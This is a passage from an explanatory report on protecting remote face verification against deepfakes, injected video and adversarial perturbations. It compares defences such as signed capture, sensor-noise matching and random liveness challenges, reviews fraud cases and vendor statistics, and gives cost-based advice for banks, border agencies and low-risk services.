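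In signed capture, the phone signs the picture itself, much as the issuing state signs the portrait on Ana's passport chip. If the phone signs her selfie as soon as the camera delivers it, changing one pixel by one step afterwards makes the signature invalid. This is the most direct defence against a perturbation, because it doesn't require any model to recognise one. But if an attacker replaces the picture before the phone signs it, or plays a face swap on a tablet in front of the lens, the signature will still be valid.

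These two checks depend more on engineering than on statistics. A buyer should ask where the signing key is stored, how much software handles the picture before it is signed, and whether anything compresses or crops it afterwards. Ordinary processing breaks a signature just as a perturbation does. The bank also needs a policy for people whose devices can't provide either kind of evidence. If it sends them to an unprotected web page, attackers will use that page too.

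#### Sensor-noise matching

Tiny manufacturing differences make some parts of a camera sensor slightly more sensitive than others, which leaves a faint, stable pattern in every picture. A service can estimate the pattern from a few photographs and look for it in later ones. In *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025) propose this as a second check when customers log in. They tested three cameras and counted a score of 50 or more as a match.

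| Registered camera | Genuine picture | Deepfake made from that camera's photo | Deepfake made from another camera's photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 101.6 | 45.4 | 0.0003 |
| Webcam | 189.2 | 0.4 | 0.00003 |
| Smartphone | 24,550 | −16,350 | −4,085 |

All the deepfakes failed, but there are only six, and the laptop one came close to passing. The swap may have kept some of the noise from the photo it started with, though one reading isn't enough to tell. That would be a problem, because attackers usually start with a photo of the victim, and the victim may have taken it with the registered camera.

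Mukherjee and Mohanty say it is almost impossible to put a camera's pattern onto a fake image, but acknowledge that image generators may learn to imitate sensor noise. They describe the pattern as robust to compression in one passage and as limited by it in another. They didn't test adversarial perturbations. A larger, practical limitation is that a person opening a first account has no registered camera, so the method can protect later logins but not the original identity check.

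### Asking the user to move

The service can also ask the applicant to perform a random series of actions, such as turning the head or covering an eye. A recording made in advance won't follow the instructions. A live face swap can follow them but may show flaws during the actions.

Firc and colleagues measured how much this helps. Each of their 108 sessions began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. A third of the sessions were genuine. The rest used face-swapped video injected through a virtual camera, half of them made with DeepFaceLive and half with FaceFusion. The volunteers impersonated 24 people.

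The forgery detector's AUC of 0.878 was measured while the volunteers held still. Averaging its score over the actions instead raised the AUC to 0.988 without retraining the detector, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in eight to about one in 80. When any one of the six volunteers was left out, the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998.

Some of that gain may come from the extra video. The comparison sets a single two-second clip against at least five later ones, and averaging several scores usually gives a steadier answer. No single type of action came close to 0.988:

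| What the volunteer did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two of these | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Holding still for longer would have been a fairer comparison. As it is, the experiment is better evidence for the whole procedure than for movement as the cause.

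Covering the face did worse than holding still against FaceFusion. The team had turned on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, which probably hid the flaws this challenge is meant to expose. They didn't test this explanation by repeating the challenge with the feature off. The result was also the only one of eight comparisons whose 95% interval excluded zero, and the team didn't correct for making eight comparisons. It is still a good reason to retest a challenge whenever the popular swapping tools change.

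The time taken to complete each action gave some further evidence. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive, and the average time per session had an AUC of 0.732. Face covering gave the strongest timing signal, with an AUC of 0.800, so that action was still of some use against FaceFusion. The delay includes the time the software needs to generate and deliver the swap, so a faster computer could shorten it. A service would also have to calibrate the timing check for genuine users with slow phones or poor connections.

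The full system, which also requires people to complete every action in time, accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). If the sessions were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.3% to 10% for accepted attacks and 3% to 26% for rejected genuine sessions. The real uncertainty is wider because the sessions came from only six people.

The true rejection rate may also be higher. Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many, but a real service would have rejected those users. At a rejection rate of 11.1%, the bank with 9,900 genuine applicants would turn away about 1,100 of them, compared with 683 in the earlier example. A bank might therefore use the full set of challenges only for applicants whose camera or phone already looks suspicious.

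The experiment included no adversarial perturbations. The challenges work by exposing flaws to the forgery detector, so a perturbation that hid those flaws could undo much of the benefit. But the attacker would have to alter live video of a moving face, with only a fraction of a second for each frame. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test.

### What documented fraud looks like

A search in December 2026 found no court case, police report or regulator's account of identity fraud in which somebody computed an adversarial perturbation to pass a face check. The search was limited, and victims often don't publish details, so it may have missed cases. The best-known candidate used a simpler method.

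MITRE (2023) cites losses of over $77 million from "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" at a foreign tax authority. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, classifies what appears to be the same case as an "Adversarial Example". According to the entry, two people in China set up a shell company and began issuing invoices through a local government's tax system in 2018.

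The news reports describe ordinary forgery. The criminals bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they then animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths. Neither report mentions a computed perturbation. People who count "adversarial attacks" from such databases could easily conclude that criminals already use the methods in research papers.

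Police sources are also cautious. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) states that most of the weaknesses academics report are "still at the laboratory testing stage", in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the report concentrates on physical spoofs, so it is weak evidence about injection. According to Biometric Update, Europol's 2025 cybercrime report mentions adversarial learning as a way to create fake digital fingerprints, not faces.

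Staff at iProov, a company that sells face checks, tested remote identity checks by attacking them. They used a widely available face-swap tool and a virtual camera to pass the liveness checks and complete verification under a false identity, according to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

#### What vendors count

Most figures on how often these attacks happen come from companies that sell protection against them. Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) covers just over 27 million selfies that the company's checks rejected as fraudulent in early 2026.

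| How the face arrived | No AI-made content found | AI-made content found |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to a real camera | 66.2% | 20.0% |
| Injected | 10.3% | 3.5% |

A perturbed face swap would belong in the smallest group, which still contains about 952,000 attempts. Virtual cameras delivered 82% of the injected selfies, and modified phones delivered the rest. Attackers injected genuine video of real people almost three times as often as AI-made faces. Persona says some of these people had been tricked into recording a selfie or had sold one without fully understanding why. It had earlier reported that criminals were selling packages of personal details, documents and a video selfie for $12.

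Persona also says that the most sophisticated attackers who inject AI-made selfies often use "artifact suppression or noise injection" to avoid detection. This is the closest thing to adversarial perturbation in real attacks that the search found. But added noise isn't necessarily computed to fool a model, and Persona gives no count, example or success rate.

The table includes only failed attempts and leaves out forgeries that passed every check, so the more often an attack succeeds, the more the table undercounts it. It also counts attempts rather than people, so one group with a bot can outweigh thousands of careful criminals. Persona treats every selfie in the data as fraudulent, although some customers set strict thresholds that probably catch genuine users too.

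Entrust reports that deepfake detections rose 165% and injection attacks rose 224% in the year to August 2026, but the injection rate rose only 40%. If both injection figures cover the same checks, the number of checks must have grown to about 2.3 times its earlier level (3.24 ÷ 1.40), and deepfakes per check rose by only about 15%. A bank that budgets for growth in attacks should ask for the rate per check.

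The two companies' totals aren't comparable either. Entrust's average of one detected deepfake every three minutes comes to about 175,000 a year, while Persona counted more than 6 million selfies with AI-made content in a few months. Different customers, definitions and bots could all contribute to that gap. The companies do agree that much of the injected material is genuine, a finding that doesn't obviously help sell forgery detectors.

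### Would a fraudster bother to compute a perturbation?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case that criminals rarely need to compute gradients. They first searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Apruzzese (2023) said in a presentation that none of these results was evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples.

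Next, they studied a commercial system that detects fake login pages from screenshots. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of those to find 100 that might be adversarial. The criminals had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or changed the style of the company's name. These tricks need no calculation, and the researchers concluded that the criminals probably had not used gradients.

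They also admit they can't be certain, because a picture doesn't show how its maker produced it. The team looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, but a successful perturbation would make the detector confidently wrong. It would have passed such a page without sending it to anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that computed perturbations are absent.

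Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers face more obstacles in real systems than in laboratory models. On Facebook, a classifier that judges content is the last of four layers, after checks for automation, illegitimate access and unusual activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attacker has the same difficulty with a bank that checks the device, the history of attempts and the face.

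Prices support this side of the argument, because a criminal who can buy genuine video of a real person for $12 has little reason to hire someone who can make perturbations. The video already matches the person and has no traces of forgery, so it can pass both models unaltered. This also partly answers the claim that better forgery detectors will push criminals towards perturbations, since they can switch to genuine video instead. Persona suggests that better detectors have already led some to do so.

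But genuine video can't respond to a random instruction. If more services issue such instructions, criminals will need a face that moves on command, which means a live swap. The forgery detector then becomes the main obstacle, and a perturbation becomes worth the effort. The attacks that are common today depend on current defences, so they are a poor guide to what criminals will do once those defences improve.

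Automation is also reducing the skill required. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the head of AI at the security company Sophos says that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more resources than computing the perturbation. Software now does some of that work. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models choose, adjust and combine attacks on forgery detectors without querying the target. Socure, an identity company that sells defences, as Persona does, has suggested that AI is expanding consumer fraud and that offenders exploit genuine identities (Singal, 2026, *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*).

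The evidence supports the sceptics' view of the current threat. Stolen photographs, genuine video and ordinary swaps explain the documented cases, and nobody has shown that perturbations add much to the losses. Services still shouldn't ignore perturbed faces, because a successful one wouldn't show up in the fraud data and they are getting easier to make. A service should first secure the route that video takes into its system, which stops injected genuine video now and would also stop most perturbed faces later.

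### What each kind of service should do first

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to decide when a hardened model is worth its lower accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are adversarial attacks, and z the accuracy that hardening costs. Let k be the cost of accepting an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the hardened one makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, their equation gives this break-even point:

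z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The hardened model is worth having if it costs less accuracy than z. For a model that is 95% accurate, the results are:

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Share of cases that are adversarial attacks | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 100 | 0.95 points |
| The same | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points |
| 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 0.94 points |
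| 100 times | 1 in 100 | 48 points |

No bank could accept a model like the one in the last row, but the row shows how heavily the result depends on two numbers that few services know. The assumptions also overstate the benefit of hardening. Adversarial training did little for unfamiliar faces in the DUMB tests, so a realistic break-even point would be lower. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need hardened models, but make an exception when an attack costs far more than an ordinary error, as with a fraudulent loan whose proceeds go abroad.

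#### A bank

The bank in the earlier examples loses $2,000 on an accepted forgery and $20 on a rejected customer, so it belongs in the rows where an attack costs 100 times as much. It should still secure the camera feed before it pays for hardened models. To do this, it should use an app with device attestation where customers' phones support it, signed capture where available, and virtual-camera detection for anyone who has to use a browser. It should add random challenges next, because they are the main defence against genuine video that reaches the models anyway.

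Reading the passport chip protects the reference portrait but not the selfie, and it isn't always an option. According to Biometric Update, the EU's cybersecurity agency has noted doubts about whether private companies in the EU may legally read the chips. Banks may eventually rely less on selfies. Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reports that NIST, Congress and the US Treasury are all advancing digital identities based on cryptography.

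A bank should also guard against fraud after an account is opened. Entrust says that banks now see more fraud against existing accounts than new ones, and suggests that criminals can target the trust an account has built up. It also describes a rise in social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates the real customer into completing the action, so every face and camera check can work perfectly and still let the fraud through.

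The bank should include perturbed face swaps in its regular testing, even if they aren't yet a common cause of its losses. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) forecasts more convincing face swaps and more scalable injection attacks within 12 to 15 months, and it advises fraud teams to stress-test their verification systems regularly. The bank should run the test twice, once on the whole service and once with the camera defences switched off. The second run shows how many of the swaps the models would stop if somebody found a new way to inject images.

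#### A border agency

At an airport gate, the agency owns the camera and officers can watch the traveller. Travellers normally cannot inject an image, so masks, prints and screens deserve most of the attention. Europol recommends adding up-to-date detection of such attacks to border systems, according to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*.

Digital alteration becomes possible again when an agency lets people upload a photograph for a visa or travel permit. An applicant could alter the file with no time limit and without having to pass the result through a camera, and the agency might then compare faces with it for years. The agency might also fail to find the same person under another name, which is the aim of someone trying to avoid a match. Taking the photograph in person removes this opportunity. Where that is impractical, the agency should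 compare the upload with a picture from its own camera at the first visit, before treating the upload as a reliable reference.

#### A low-risk service

Some services ask for a selfie only to discourage duplicate accounts or before granting a small discount. Persona says that a missed fake costs some of its customers only a few dollars and others tens of thousands. If an accepted attack costs about the same as an ordinary mistake and 1 case in 10,000 is adversarial, hardening is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Every method described here reduces it by much more.

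Such a service benefits more from detecting virtual cameras, limiting retries and searching for nearly identical selfies. These measures also work against bots that send thousands of crude fakes, which are a more likely problem than one carefully perturbed face. The service should avoid routine challenges that turn away one genuine user in nine, since the lost customers would probably cost more than the fraud. If it later adds something worth stealing, such as stored money or credit, it should repeat the calculation before launching the feature.
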